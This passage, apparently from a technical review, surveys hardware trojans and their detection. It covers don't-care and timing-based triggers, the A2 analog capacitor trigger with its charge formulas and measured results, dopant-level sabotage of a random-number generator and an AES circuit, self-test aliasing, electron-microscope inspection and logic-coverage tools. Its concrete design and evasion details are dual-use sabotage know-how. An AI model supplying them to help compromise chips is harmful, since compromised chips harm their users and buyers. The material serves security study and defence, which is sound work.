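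The software found four unchecked conditions for the output of the queue without the trojan. The solver cleared three. The fourth, an attempt to read from an empty queue, exposed a real bug. If another part of the chip wrote a byte at the same moment, the queue output random data instead of that byte. The designers hadn't considered this case, and the test plan didn't cover it. When Fern and Cheng added the trojan, the solver's examples included the combination that opens the shortcut.

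Fern and Cheng also examined the adder, using 48 assertions from Arm for 17 bus signals. The analysis took about five seconds and found 31 unchecked conditions in the clean design. The solver cleared 27, leaving four for an engineer to review. Two showed that data could appear on the read lines during reset, including unused register bits that a trojan could fill. The other two were false alarms, which occurred because the adder prepares its answer one tick before declaring it valid. This is a manageable amount of work for an adder, but a full chip has many more signals, and Fern and Cheng did not measure how the number of false alarms grows.

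The method also has blind spots. It leaves out any signal that no assertion is meant to check. It counts a signal as checked whenever any relevant assertion is active, even if that assertion would allow many wrong values. It also uses only situations that the simulation reached, so incomplete tests produce an incomplete list. Fern and Cheng recommend using it only with a mature test suite in which every assertion has been active at least once.

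*Assertain* (2026) tries to fill the gaps by using language models to write new security assertions. If the design fails one, *Assertain* treats the failure as a possible missing protection, whereas an engineer would often conclude that the model had got the design wrong. In one design a stored hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, never changed, so an attacker who had recorded a valid exchange might be able to replay it. This approach could reveal rules the verification team never thought of. But a language model can also invent a requirement that the design has no reason to meet, so somebody still has to decide which gaps are harmful.

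### Don't cares that nobody wrote

Even RTL that contains no X can turn into a netlist with unspecified behaviour. Dai and Yavuz (2021), in *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, studied state machines, the circuits that keep track of which step a design is at. One of their examples, an audio-compression circuit, stores its step in three bits and uses six of the eight possible codes. It should never enter the other two, but an attacker with physical access might force it into one by disturbing the supply voltage, and a trojan can be designed to activate when that happens.

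Dai and Yavuz work out which states the circuit can reach from its normal start. They then look for transitions that lead from an unreachable state back to a reachable one, and check whether the circuit behaves differently after taking one. They found two such transitions in the RTL of the audio circuit and 12 in the netlists that two synthesis programs produced from it. Checking only the RTL would have missed most of them.

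The method produced no false alarms on the benchmarks and did not need a clean reference design, but it was slow. Finding the transitions took 47 seconds in the audio circuit's RTL, about an hour in one netlist and more than five hours in the other. The user must also specify which variable holds the state and how many clock ticks to explore.

*Why You Should Care About Don't Cares* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes trojans that remain possible even when the designers specify the circuit completely. Two wires inside a circuit often depend on the same earlier signal, so some combinations of their values never occur. For example, the wires may never both be 1. A trojan that leaks the key only when both are 1 passes an equivalence check because it leaves the circuit's logical function unchanged, whereas Fern's don't-care trojans pass because the RTL permits many different circuits.

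Hu and colleagues made the impossible combination occur by running the chip too fast. They put such a trojan into an AES circuit on an FPGA designed to run at 100 MHz, and at that speed the circuit encrypted every message correctly. At 232 MHz, one of the two signals arrived too late, so the trojan received an outdated value and both signals appeared to be 1. The circuit then often output key bytes instead of encrypted data. Hu and colleagues recovered the whole 128-bit key by feeding in random messages and noting the most common value of each output byte.

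Synthesis software can remove some of these trojans by accident, because a circuit for an impossible case is redundant and optimisation deletes redundant logic. In the largest of 11 test circuits, Hu and colleagues inserted 1,947 trojans that relied on impossible combinations. A standard optimisation script left 915 in place, while the most thorough don't-care optimisation removed them all, as it did in the other ten circuits. This defence is useful to a buyer who receives RTL or a netlist and synthesises it again, but not to one who receives a finished layout. Testers could also raise the clock speed step by step, as the attacker does, while watching for suspicious outputs.

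The attack on AES needed control of the chip's clock, which seems to require physical access to the device. *X-Attack* (Mahmoud, Hu and Stojilović) showed that such access isn't necessary on FPGAs shared by several customers, where one customer could activate a trojan in another's circuit without any physical or logical connection to it. *X-Attack 2.0* (Mahmoud, Shokry and Lenders, 2024) examined the use of "power wasters" for this purpose. These circuits draw so much current that the supply voltage drops for neighbouring circuits, which delays their signals. An ordinary logic model includes neither the voltage nor the delay, so in that model the combination that activates the trojan is impossible.

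## How does the analog trojan A2 escape digital verification?

The AES trojan that Hu and colleagues built consists of ordinary gates, and only the condition that activates it is missing from the logic model. A2's trigger is an analog circuit rather than a logic circuit. Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan described A2 in 2016 and had a working processor made with the trojan inside. The trigger counts events, much as a digital time bomb does, but keeps the count as a voltage on a capacitor, which stores electric charge.

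Yang and colleagues assume that everyone who handles the chip before the foundry is honest and makes no mistakes, so every check on the design files runs before the trojan exists. Those checks would also miss a digital trojan added at the foundry. The finished chips go back to an honest customer, who can run any practical test, and the attacker doesn't know which tests the customer will choose.

A2 uses a capacitor mainly to keep the trojan small. A well-hidden digital trigger needs dozens of gates, which have to fit into gaps in the layout, draw power, and are visible under a microscope. A trojan without a trigger can be smaller, but it acts all the time, so ordinary tests are more likely to reveal it. Yang and colleagues wanted a circuit about the size of one gate that would stay inactive through testing.

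### A counter made from a capacitor

The attacker picks a wire that rarely changes value in ordinary use but that a program can toggle rapidly. In the simpler version of A2, the wire carries the divide-by-zero flag. Ordinary programs rarely divide by zero, let alone many times in a row.

The trigger contains a small capacitor and a larger one. Each time the wire toggles (switches to its other value and back), the small capacitor fills from the power supply and then shares its charge with the large one, raising the large one's voltage by a step. Charge also leaks away constantly, so the voltage falls when the wire goes quiet. If the wire toggles fast enough, the voltage passes a threshold and activates the payload. The payload is an extra gate on the reset line of the register bit that records whether the processor is running an ordinary program or the operating system. Flipping that bit gives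 the attacker's program full control of the processor.

Yang and colleagues first considered a standard circuit that feeds a capacitor from a fixed current. With capacitors small enough to hide, the current would have had to be a few billionths of an ampere, and a current that small varies a lot from chip to chip. Sharing charge between two capacitors avoids the problem, because the size of each step then depends on their ratio:

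ΔV = Cunit · (VDD − V₀) / (Cunit + Cmain)

Cunit is the small capacitor, Cmain the large one, VDD the supply voltage and V₀ the voltage on the large capacitor just before the step. The steps shrink as the capacitor fills, since each toggle closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the supply voltage. Call that fraction r, which equals Cunit / (Cunit + Cmain). Starting from an empty capacitor and ignoring leakage, the voltage after n toggles is

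Vₙ = VDD · [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

The trigger fires once Vₙ reaches the threshold Vth, which takes

n ≥ ln(1 − Vth/VDD) / ln(1 − r)

toggles. To illustrate with invented values, suppose the large capacitor is ten times the size of the small one, the supply is 1 volt, the threshold is 0.5 volts and nothing leaks. Then r is 1/11. The first toggle brings the voltage to 0.09 volts and the second to 0.17. After seven toggles it stands at 0.49, just short of the threshold, and the eighth takes it to 0.53.

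### Why leakage helps the attacker

With leakage, the speed of the toggles matters as well as their number. Guo, Zhu and colleagues, in *When Capacitors Attack*, work out the minimum rate:

f > Ileak / [Cunit · (VDD − Vth)]

Here f is the number of toggles per second and Ileak is the current leaking from the large capacitor. The denominator is the charge a toggle can add when the voltage is close to the threshold. Below the minimum rate, more charge leaks away between toggles than each toggle adds, so the trigger never fires, no matter how long the toggling continues.

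A2 is less likely to activate by accident than a trojan that uses a digital counter without a reset, because A2's capacitor loses the charge from a stray toggle within microseconds. The digital counter keeps a count of every division by zero since the chip was switched on, so a few stray ones each day will eventually reach any threshold.

The trigger time is how long the wire must keep toggling before the payload acts. The retention time is how long the trigger stays on after the toggling stops.

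Retention matters most when an attacker combines two triggers so that the payload acts only if both are on. A program can toggle the two wires alternately, which gives each wire only half the toggles, or it can activate one trigger first, which must then stay on while the second trigger's capacitor fills. The two-stage version of A2 uses wires that signal signed and unsigned division, two variants of the same instruction. Yang and colleagues chose them because compilers, which turn source code into processor instructions, are unlikely to produce code that keeps switching between the two variants.

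### Ten chips at six temperatures

Yang and colleagues had to manufacture the processor to find out whether the whole attack worked. Logic simulators can run a processor for thousands of clock ticks but don't track capacitor voltages. Circuit simulators track them but are far too slow to run an entire processor for that long. In their conference talk, Yang and colleagues report ordering 100 chips from an offshore manufacturer. Production took three months, and making real chips added a year to the project.

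The processor was the OR1200, an open-source design that Yang and colleagues compare to a mid-range Arm chip. They had it made in a 65-nanometre process and put both versions of A2 into each chip. The two-stage version changed an unused timer setting instead of the privilege bit, so that they could tell the two apart. Both versions worked on all ten chips tested, at each of six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C.

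Each chip also had separate copies of the triggers, which the researchers could drive directly to count the toggles. The low-leakage trigger in the table uses transistors with thicker insulation and takes up about 70% more room than the compact one. The two-stage attack relies on the low-leakage trigger because it stays on longer.

| Trigger | Toggles per second | Toggles needed (average measured) | Toggles needed (simulated) |
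|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 120 million | 7.4 | 7 |
| Compact | 34.3 million | 8.4 | 8 |
| Compact | 10.9 million | 11.6 | 10 |
| Low-leakage | 120 million | 12.6 | 14 |
| Low-leakage | 9.2 million | 11.6 | 13 |
| Low-leakage | 1.9 million | 13.5 | 12 |

At the highest rate, the compact trigger fires after about 62 nanoseconds. It stays on for roughly one microsecond afterwards, while the low-leakage trigger stays on for about five microseconds.

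Leakage affected the compact trigger at its slowest rate, 10.9 million toggles a second, where it never fired on two of the ten chips. The paper labels the average of 11.6 at this rate as a ten-chip figure, but it can cover at most eight. Leakage didn't prevent the attack on the processor, because the attack program can toggle its wire up to 60 million times a second.

The trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, or about 0.0006% of the chip's 2.1 square millimetres. This is far below the upper bound of 0.08% that Yang and colleagues give for A2. A digital circuit that they designed to do the same job needed 91 cells and about 30 times the area. They easily found room even though cells filled 80% of their layout, compared with the usual 60–70%.

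The trojan's effects on power and timing are just as small. In simulation, the compact trigger draws 0.5 microwatts when its wire toggles at the full speed of the attack, and far less the rest of the time. That is 0.008% of the 6.2 milliwatts measured for the whole idle chip, and the measurements varied by up to 3 microwatts. The attack programs drew 19.5 and 22.6 milliwatts, within the range of 16.6 to 23.7 milliwatts for ordinary programs. The trigger also slows the wire it monitors by 1.2 picoseconds, which is 0.03% of a 4-nanosecond clock period, although the paper prints 0.33%.

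### How strong is the evidence that A2 stays hidden?

Yang and colleagues tested whether normal software would activate the trojan by running five programs from MiBench, a collection of 31 benchmark programs for small processors. Each program came from a different category, and none activated either version of the trojan at any of the six temperatures tested.

That result is encouraging for an attacker, but the test wasn't demanding. Yang and colleagues had used MiBench programs in simulation to find wires that rarely change, so it is not surprising that MiBench programs rarely changed them. Five everyday programs are a poor substitute for the tests a verification team writes for odd cases such as division by zero.

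The talk gives a toggle rate of 0.0002 for a benchmark that does a lot of division. If that means toggles per clock tick, the rate on a 240 MHz chip is 48,000 toggles a second, less than 1/200 of the rate at which two of the compact triggers already failed to fire. But the toggles could come in bursts, and eight within a quarter of a microsecond would be enough to fire a trigger.

Even if a test activated A2, the testers might not notice, because most programs run the same way with or without operating-system privileges. To detect the change, a test would have to check the privilege bit itself or try something that an ordinary program isn't allowed to do.

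The chip proves that the circuit works, but it is weaker evidence that a foundry employee could target a large commercial processor correctly. The employee would see only unlabelled shapes in the layout and would have to work out which wire to monitor and which register to change, whereas Yang and colleagues had produced the layout themselves and knew what everything was called. They argue that standard software can recover a netlist from a layout, and they did identify the privilege register in a netlist without meaningful names. They expect a modern PC processor to offer more suitable wires, but its duplicate arithmetic units would make it harder for an attack program to control which wire toggles.

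### Heat and manufacturing variation

Leakage grows exponentially with temperature, so a hot chip generally needs more and faster toggles than a cold chip. Supply voltage has a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues varied it between 0.8 and 1.2 volts and could still activate the triggers.

Leakage varies from chip to chip, so a trigger that is too sensitive will fire on some chips during testing or normal use, while one that isn't sensitive enough will never fire on others. Yang and colleagues tuned their trigger for reliability because they had few chips and no control over the manufacturing process. A real attacker might accept a trojan that works on only some of the chips if that made it harder to find.

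Temperature could become part of the trigger. Yang and colleagues point out that a wire toggling fairly slowly can activate the trigger only when the chip is cold, and they suggest, half in jest, an attack that works at the North Pole but not in the tropics. A customer who tested such a chip only at room temperature could apply the right inputs without activating the trojan.

A2 was difficult to build in the 65-nanometre process because the transistors have a very thin insulating layer, through which charge escapes easily. Older processes have a thicker layer, and newer ones use materials that insulate better. Yang and colleagues also simulated the trigger in a low-power variant of the same process and found it easier to build there. However, ten chips from a single order show little about how leakage varies between production runs, and a trojan in a mass-produced chip would have to work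 despite that variation for years.

### What the models leave out and what testers don't try

Logic simulation can't represent a half-charged capacitor, so it would miss A2's trigger even if an engineer obtained the foundry's altered layout. The simulation would show the wire toggling but not the charge building up. An engineer could imitate the trigger digitally with a counter that runs down over time, but would only think to add one if they already knew about the trigger.

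Circuit simulation doesn't have this limitation, and its predictions for A2 were within two toggles of the measured averages. But it is too slow for a whole processor, and it needs a file that contains the trojan, which the customer doesn't have when the foundry is the attacker.

Designers can miss this kind of behaviour even when nobody is trying to hide it. Guo and colleagues apply the same model of accumulating charge to Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that an attacker can use without changing the hardware. Repeatedly activating one row of memory cells makes the cells in the next row lose charge faster. If that happens often enough before the chip's next routine refresh, a stored bit flips.

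Tests on a finished chip can trigger A2 because the chip contains the capacitor, whether or not any model includes it. A test would activate A2 if it toggled the right wire about ten times, fast enough. Guo and colleagues accept that exhaustive testing could in theory expose such a trigger, but put the chance of hitting it close to zero. Their estimate is reasonable for tests that aren't looking for A2, but a tester who knew about this kind of trojan would have far fewer possibilities to search than for a digital trigger with a 64-bit secret value.

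Yang and colleagues found that about 3% of the OR1200's wires hardly ever changed while a benchmark ran. On a chip with 100,000 wires, that would leave roughly 3,000 candidates for the trigger, or 4.5 million pairs if the trojan needs two wires. At 10 microseconds per attempt, trying every pair would take about 45 seconds, whereas trying every 64-bit value would take centuries. But testers would first have to find inputs that make each wire toggle quickly, which may be hard or impossible for many wires deep inside a processor.

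Designers can get around this by adding test circuitry that toggles the suspicious wires directly. *DELTA* (Gupta, Desai and colleagues, 2022) describes a technique called BIAS, in which the added circuit alternates between rapid toggling and normal operation while testers compare the chip's outputs and internal states with the expected ones. The circuit takes up room on the chip, and designers have to choose which wires to toggle before they know what an attacker will do.

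Bilgic and Ozev's *Guaranteed Activation of Capacitive Trojan Triggers During Post Production Test* describes a way to activate the trigger without knowing which wire the attacker chose. Testers pulse the supply voltage during the factory test, which opens another path for charge to reach the trojan's capacitor. The trigger then activates even though the attacker's condition hasn't occurred, and testers can look for its effects with electrical measurements. The paper reports that this works in circuit simulations even for the smallest triggers, but the method hasn't been tried on real silicon the way A2 has. Still, it suggests that A2 escapes factory tests partly because testers don't usually try this. Other defences against A2 work outside the factory test. For example, R2D2 monitors wires while the chip is in use, and *T-TER* (2019) uses protective wiring.

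### Variants of the capacitor trigger

In 2019, Guo and colleagues used software to search a design for A2, whose structure was already known. The software examines a transistor-level netlist, looks for A2's arrangement of capacitors and switches, and traces the connections to the chip's registers. They hid several versions of the trigger in a small microcontroller, and the software found all of them in 5.8 seconds without flagging any normal capacitors.

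Later that year, Bidmeshki, Subramani and Makris simulated A2 and five alternatives in a 15-nanometre process for *Revisiting Capacitor-Based Trojan Design*, and all six worked as triggers. Guo and colleagues had considered four ways of arranging two capacitors and concluded that only A2's could accumulate enough charge, but two of the working alternatives used arrangements they had dismissed as harmless. In one of these, the large capacitor starts full and the toggles drain it. Another alternative divides the large capacitor into smaller ones, which defeats a search for unusually large capacitors.

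Bidmeshki and colleagues conclude that the search software would miss all five alternatives, because each breaks one of the software's assumptions, and they say their list may be incomplete. The perfect score Guo and colleagues reported therefore applies to one family of circuits, and an attacker can choose another. The software also needs a netlist that contains the trojan, so it can't help a customer whose foundry changes the layout after the check.

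The five alternatives still need software to toggle something inside the chip. DELTA, the trigger that Gupta and colleagues designed, uses the toggling of the chip's clock, which never stops while the chip is running. Software only has to hold some other wire at 1 for long enough, just under 400 nanoseconds (40 clock ticks) in one configuration. That wire can toggle often, as long as ordinary programs never hold it at 1 for that long. R2D2 monitors quiet wires for rapid toggling, so it doesn't detect this trigger.

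In simulation, BIAS did better against one of DELTA's two versions. It exposed that version in five of six test conditions when the trigger used the same clock as the test circuitry, but in none when the trigger used a delayed copy of that clock. It never exposed the other version.

DELTA's flexibility requires a larger circuit, with 29 or 32 transistors compared with the 7 or 11 that Gupta and colleagues count for A2's trigger. DELTA's power use is uncertain, since the paper's abstract gives 1 microwatt and its conclusion gives 2 for one version and 17 for the other. Gupta and colleagues tested DELTA only in simulation. For A2, simulation predicted the number of toggles well but put the retention time of the low-leakage trigger at 25 microseconds, about five times the measured value. DELTA's timing also depends on leakage, so real chips could differ noticeably from the published figures.

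An attacker can also build a trigger that doesn't need a wire. *Large Delay Analog Trojans* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2021) describes one that uses tiny leakage currents to charge a capacitor so slowly that the payload acts only after testing is over. This reverses the role of leakage in A2, where it drains the capacitor. Test inputs can't make such a trigger fire sooner because it doesn't respond to them.

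### Analog circuits and sensors as targets

A2 puts an analog trigger into a digital chip, where verification engineers don't expect one. More recent work has looked at trojans in analog circuits. *LATENT* (2025) uses a language model to devise trojans for analog netlists and requires that a dormant trojan hardly change the circuit's performance. An extra capacitor doesn't look out of place in an analog circuit, but its effects are harder to hide there because designers routinely simulate voltages and currents.

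*SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) extended the idea to sensors. Activating A2 requires running a program on the target machine, whereas these trojans respond to light, sound, ultrasound or radio waves that the attacker sends from outside. Once active, they can make a sensor report a false value or stop working. Wang and colleagues altered 14 sensors of six kinds, including microphones, thermometers and pressure sensors. They tried to activate each trojan 50 times, with success rates from 82% to 100% and an average above 95%. The trojans with a separate trigger circuit never went off by accident in the trials.

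Some of these triggers also contain a capacitor that must charge before the trigger fires. This takes about four seconds, which Wang and colleagues consider long enough to outlast a brief factory test. The capacitor charges slowly because it is hundreds of millions of times larger than those in A2, and it is far too large to hide among the gates of a processor. Wang and colleagues built their trojans on circuit boards from ready-made parts, and the most compact measures about 6 by 2 millimetres, roughly a thousand times the length and width of A2's trigger.

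They expect that an attacker could shrink the circuits, but haven't shown it on a chip. The headline average, a change of less than 5% in the altered sensors, covers drift, background noise and response time but not power consumption, which changed by 13.6% in one temperature sensor and 16.5% in a tilt sensor. Someone with a clean sensor for comparison could measure a difference that large with ordinary equipment.

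## Can a chip be sabotaged without any added circuit?

A2 is tiny, but it still adds a circuit to the layout. An attacker at the foundry could instead change the silicon of existing transistors without adding anything. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) presents trojans that leave every wire and shape in place.

### Changing the impurities in a transistor

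Pure silicon conducts poorly, so foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants. Some dopants supply spare electrons, making the silicon n-type, while others leave it short of electrons, making it p-type. Current flows easily from p-type to n-type silicon but hardly at all the other way. Each transistor sits in a larger region of silicon, called a well, of the opposite type to the transistor's contacts. The boundary between the two types insulates the transistor from the well.

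The simplest gate, an inverter, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. One of its two transistors can connect the output to the supply voltage, which counts as a 1, and the other can connect it to ground, which counts as a 0. If the foundry uses the wrong type of dopant in parts of both, the first transistor loses the boundary that insulates the output from the well, which carries the supply voltage. The output is then permanently connected to the supply voltage, and the second transistor can no longer connect it to ground, so the gate outputs 1 whatever its input. A similar change fixes the output at 0, and doping only part of a transistor's area weakens the transistor.

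There is little doubt that the technique works physically, although Becker and colleagues used layouts and simulations and do not report a manufactured chip. They point out that some commercial chips already use a very similar technique to hide what their gates do from potential copiers. Shiozaki, Hori and Fujino (2014), in *Diffusion Programmable Device*, confirmed by experiment that cells of this kind can work as AND, OR, XOR and XNOR gates.

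### A random-number generator with 32 random bits

A gate stuck at one value usually just makes the chip malfunction. Becker and colleagues needed a circuit where constant values would help an attacker, so they chose a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use random numbers as encryption keys, so anyone who can predict them can read the encrypted data.

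The generator collects electrical noise and uses it to fill two 128-bit registers, K and c. To produce a random number r, it adds 1 to c and encrypts the result with AES, using K as the key:

r = AES_K(c)

It then changes the contents of both registers and regularly mixes in fresh noise. An outsider has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing r.

The trojan fixes all 128 bits of K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker knows. With n = 32, 224 of the 256 bits are constant, and r can take only 2³² values, or about 4.3 billion. Paar, one of the trojan's designers, says in the lecture *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans* (2022) that trying them all takes a few seconds. The foundry would have to alter four of the 32 transistors in each affected memory element, or about 900 transistors in total.

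The output still looks random because AES turns similar inputs into completely different outputs. Becker and colleagues tested the version with n = 32 using the standard randomness suite from NIST, the US standards institute, and it passed every test. These tests look for patterns in the bits, such as too many ones or unusually long runs.

The trojan passed the NIST suite because the suite doesn't measure how many different numbers the generator can produce. A tester could have caught it with a cruder check, by storing a few hundred thousand numbers in a few megabytes and looking for duplicates. With only 2³² possible values, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 numbers, whereas a sound generator would need about 2 × 10¹⁹. With n = 64, the tester would need about five billion numbers, but the attacker would have up to 2⁶⁴ values to search.

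### How a wrong circuit gets the right signature

Intel left scan chains and test ports out of its generator because an attacker could misuse them, so ordinary factory tests cannot read the circuit's internal values. With that access, they should easily find this trojan, since a memory element with a constant output is a standard stuck-at fault. In place of scan chains and test ports, the generator has a built-in self-test that runs each time the chip is switched on. Becker and colleagues conclude that a trojan that passes the self-test also passes functional testing.

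Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015), in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, explain how built-in self-test (BIST) works. A small circuit generates a fixed series of test patterns, and another compresses the responses into a short number called a signature. The chip passes if the signature matches a stored value. Compression saves space, as the full test data for a design with millions of gates can run to several gigabits. But many different series of responses share each signature, so a faulty circuit can produce the right one, which engineers call aliasing. For a signature of m bits, the chance that aliasing hides a random fault is at most about 1 in 2^m.

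Dubrova and colleagues give an example with a toy random-number generator and a 4-bit signature that starts at 0000. For each response, the circuit moves the signature's bits one place to the right, and if a 1 drops off the end, it flips the first and last bits. It then flips every signature bit where the response has a 1. The trojan holds the third bit of every response at 0.

| Test pattern | Correct response | Signature so far | Response with trojan | Signature so far |
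|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0011 | 0011 | **0001** | 0001 |
| 2 | 1101 | 0101 | 1101 | 0100 |
| 3 | 1010 | 0001 | **1000** | 1010 |
| 4 | 1110 | 0111 | **1100** | 1001 |
| 5 | 1100 | 0110 | 1100 | 0001 |
| 6 | 0011 | 0000 | **0001** | 1000 |
| 7 | 1101 | 1101 | 1101 | 1001 |
| 8 | 1010 | **0101** | **1000** | **0101** |

Five of the eight responses are wrong, but both signatures end at 0101. (The paper misprints the last response with the trojan as 0001, which would give a different signature.)

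The self-test in the Intel-based design compresses four 128-bit outputs into 32 bits, so a random defect has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of going undetected. This protects well against accidental defects. But the test replaces the noise with a known series of bits, so an attacker can simulate it in advance and try different constants for K and c until the signature is correct. Becker and colleagues put the average at 2³¹ tries. For independent guesses it is 2³², but a computer can manage either. The finished trojan passes the self-test, which still detects genuine defects and so raises no suspicion.

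The search works only because the attacker knows the test patterns before the chip is made. Dubrova and colleagues propose two ways to prevent this. In the first, the owner programs a key into the chip after manufacture, and the test patterns depend on that key. The owner also calculates the matching signature and stores it on the chip. The key can safely become public later, because by then the attacker can no longer change the constants. In the second, a central computer sends each device new starting values for every test, and the device sends back its signature. This uses some network traffic but tests the circuit with more patterns over time.

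With either method, the attacker's constants would have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing a given test. The foundry could still sabotage the self-test so that it always reports a pass. An owner with a programmable signature could check for this by storing a wrong signature and seeing whether the test fails. The central computer avoids the problem if it compares the signatures itself, because the chip then has to return the correct one. Dubrova and colleagues leave open whether attackers could find another way around their methods.

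### A leak in the power consumption

The second trojan that Becker and colleagues designed never produces a wrong output, so a better self-test would not catch it. It targets part of an AES circuit built to keep attackers from learning the key by measuring power consumption. The circuit sends each signal alongside its inverse, and a random bit decides which wire carries which, so the power drawn should depend little on the data.

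The trojan changes the doping in two of the gates that compute a single AND operation. According to figures in Becker and colleagues' conference slides, this raises the operation's energy use by nearly 80% when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, whatever the value of the random bit. For all other inputs, energy use falls by 3–5%.

An attacker who can measure the chip's power consumption guesses part of the key, uses the guess to predict when the extra power should appear, and compares the prediction with the measurements. In simulated measurements, the right guess gave a correlation of up to 0.9971, where 1 is a perfect match. Three common power attacks that don't account for the extra power worked no better on the altered circuit than on the original.

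The sabotage lies entirely in unmodelled behaviour. The circuit computes the right answer for every input, so it would pass even an exhaustive functional test. However, the attacker has to get close enough to measure the chip, and real measurements contain noise that the simulated ones may not.

### Slow and ageing transistors

According to Yang and colleagues, a dopant trojan is very hard to see, but tests are more likely to catch it because it can only use circuits that the designers put there, which makes an elaborate trigger difficult to build. The random-number generator fits this description, since its trojan is always on and depends on a weak self-test. The power leak is an exception because functional tests don't measure power.

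An attacker can also get something like a trigger from the circuit's own timing. A signal passes through a chain of gates, and the delays must add up to less than one clock period:

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k < T

Suppose a chain has ten gates with delays of 90 picoseconds each, and the clock period is 1,000 picoseconds. The signal takes 900 picoseconds and arrives in time. If a foundry slows each gate by 12 picoseconds, the total becomes 1,020, and the next part of the chip reads an outdated value. Another ten-gate chain that shares only five of the slowed gates takes 960 picoseconds and still works.

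The error appears only when a change travels down the whole slow chain, which takes two consecutive inputs, one to set the gates up and one to make them switch. An attacker would choose a chain that very few pairs of inputs activate, so that the result resembles a digital trigger but needs no trigger circuit. Factory tests include patterns for slow signals, but a large circuit has too many chains to test them all.

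A drop in supply voltage can also trigger a trojan. In *Parametric Trojans for Fault-Injection Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware*, Kumar, Jovanovic and colleagues (2014) changed the doping of chosen transistors in a circuit for PRINCE, a compact encryption method. When the voltage drops by 20%, the trojans activate with a probability of 0.001, and the attacker uses the resulting errors to attack the encryption. If that probability applies to each encryption, 5,000 encryptions at the lower voltage would produce at least one error with 99% probability. A tester would therefore have a good chance of finding such a trojan at the lower voltage but would probably miss it at the normal one.

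Trojans that leak through power consumption can also have triggers. *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (Ghandali, Moos and colleagues, 2020) describes one in a circuit with mathematically proven protection against basic power attacks. The circuit starts to leak only after the attacker triggers the trojan.

A chip altered to age faster can fail without further action from the attacker. Becker and colleagues discuss an earlier design by Shiyanovskii and colleagues that changes the concentration of dopants so that transistors wear out sooner. Dubrova and colleagues mention thinner wires and exposure to radiation as other ways to make a chip unreliable. Such a chip can pass its tests when new, but the attacker can't predict exactly when it will fail and can usually only disable it. Manufacturers can speed up ageing with heat and high voltage, but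 this wears out the chips, so they can test only a sample this way. A foundry could sabotage just some of the chips and hope that none of them end up in the sample.

### Dopants under an electron microscope

Becker and colleagues expected their trojans to be practically invisible, since inspectors compare the shapes of wires and transistors, which the trojans don't change. Even in heavily doped silicon, only about one atom in 240 is a dopant. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish the types of dopant.

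Researchers used an effect called passive voltage contrast to detect swapped dopants under a microscope. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the chip's surface, leaving it positively charged. A contact joined to a large conducting region can draw replacement electrons from it, so the contact stays near its original voltage and looks bright. If a boundary between p-type and n-type silicon cuts the contact off from that region, the contact stays charged, pulls some of the escaping electrons back and looks dark. Swapping the dopant changes which boundaries exist, and therefore how bright the contact looks.

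Sugawara and colleagues tried this on a chip made in an old 180-nanometre process. The chip contained no trojan, but it had 100 cells, in ten configurations, that hide their function in the same way. Shiozaki and colleagues had developed these cells. Sugawara and colleagues could hardly tell them apart under an optical microscope, but under the electron microscope they could distinguish all four combinations of contact and well.

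The inspection has to include the layer where the wires meet the silicon. Telling all four combinations apart there takes four times the magnification used for a metal layer, and so up to 16 times as many images. In the journal version, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) estimate that an AES circuit of about 15,000 gates takes 77 images at the lower magnification. At that rate, imaging this layer of a processor the size of Leon3 would take about 9,200 images, or up to 148,000 at the higher magnification.

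Imaging at the lower magnification, the cheaper option, may be enough to detect the stuck gates. At that magnification, p-type contacts in an n-type well look white and the other three combinations look black. Each stuck gate that Becker and colleagues describe changes at least one of those white contacts, so the change should be visible. Imaging may not reveal trojans that slow or age a transistor, because they can keep the same type of dopant and change only its amount or the area it covers. Sugawara and colleagues tested only for the type.

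The chip was also much simpler than a modern processor. Sugawara and colleagues expect the number of images per gate to stay the same in newer processes, and others have since applied related methods to commercial chips. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* shows doping differences across an area of about 0.8 by 0.8 millimetres on an Opteron server processor. Vickers, Freeman and Leslie (2023), in *Voltage Contrast Within Electron Microscopy*, discuss using voltage contrast to debug modern chips, though all three work for a company that makes the microscopes.

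Sugawara and colleagues point out that better methods for seeing doping hurt designers who use it to protect their circuits from copying. The same kind of protection can also hide a trojan. Paar describes one called Doppelganger, which uses gates with dummy inputs that look connected but have no effect. A person who reconstructs the circuit from images sees an ordinary encryption unit, but the real circuit hides the encryption key in a random-looking value that accompanies each message. Only six signals need dummy connections, in a unit equivalent to about 16,700 simple gates. Paar says that all existing methods that analyse the reconstructed circuit without running it fail to find this trojan. But when the value contains only 32 random bits, it starts to repeat after roughly 65,000 messages, so a tester who suspects a Doppelganger can look for repeats.

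## Do tools that look for suspicious logic find trojans?

An engineer who has a chip's RTL or netlist doesn't need to trigger a trojan to find it, because the trojan's logic is in the file. But that logic may be a few hundred gates among more than a million. Since 2010, researchers have built tools that narrow the search by looking for logic that seems to do nothing. Other researchers, and sometimes the same ones, have then designed trojans that these tools miss.

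### Logic that the tests never use

Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, considered a dishonest designer or outside supplier who adds a trojan before functional verification. They assumed that the tests could be trusted. A test that activated the trojan would probably have failed, so the trojan should be in logic that did not affect the result of any test.

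Verification teams already measure code coverage, the share of code lines that their tests run, and lines that never ran are an obvious place to look for a trojan. Hicks and colleagues show that a trojan can easily avoid this check. In their example, a small circuit has two control bits and outputs the attacker's value only when both are 1. Tests with the settings 00, 01 and 10 run every line of the code, so coverage reaches 100% even though the circuit never outputs the attacker's value.

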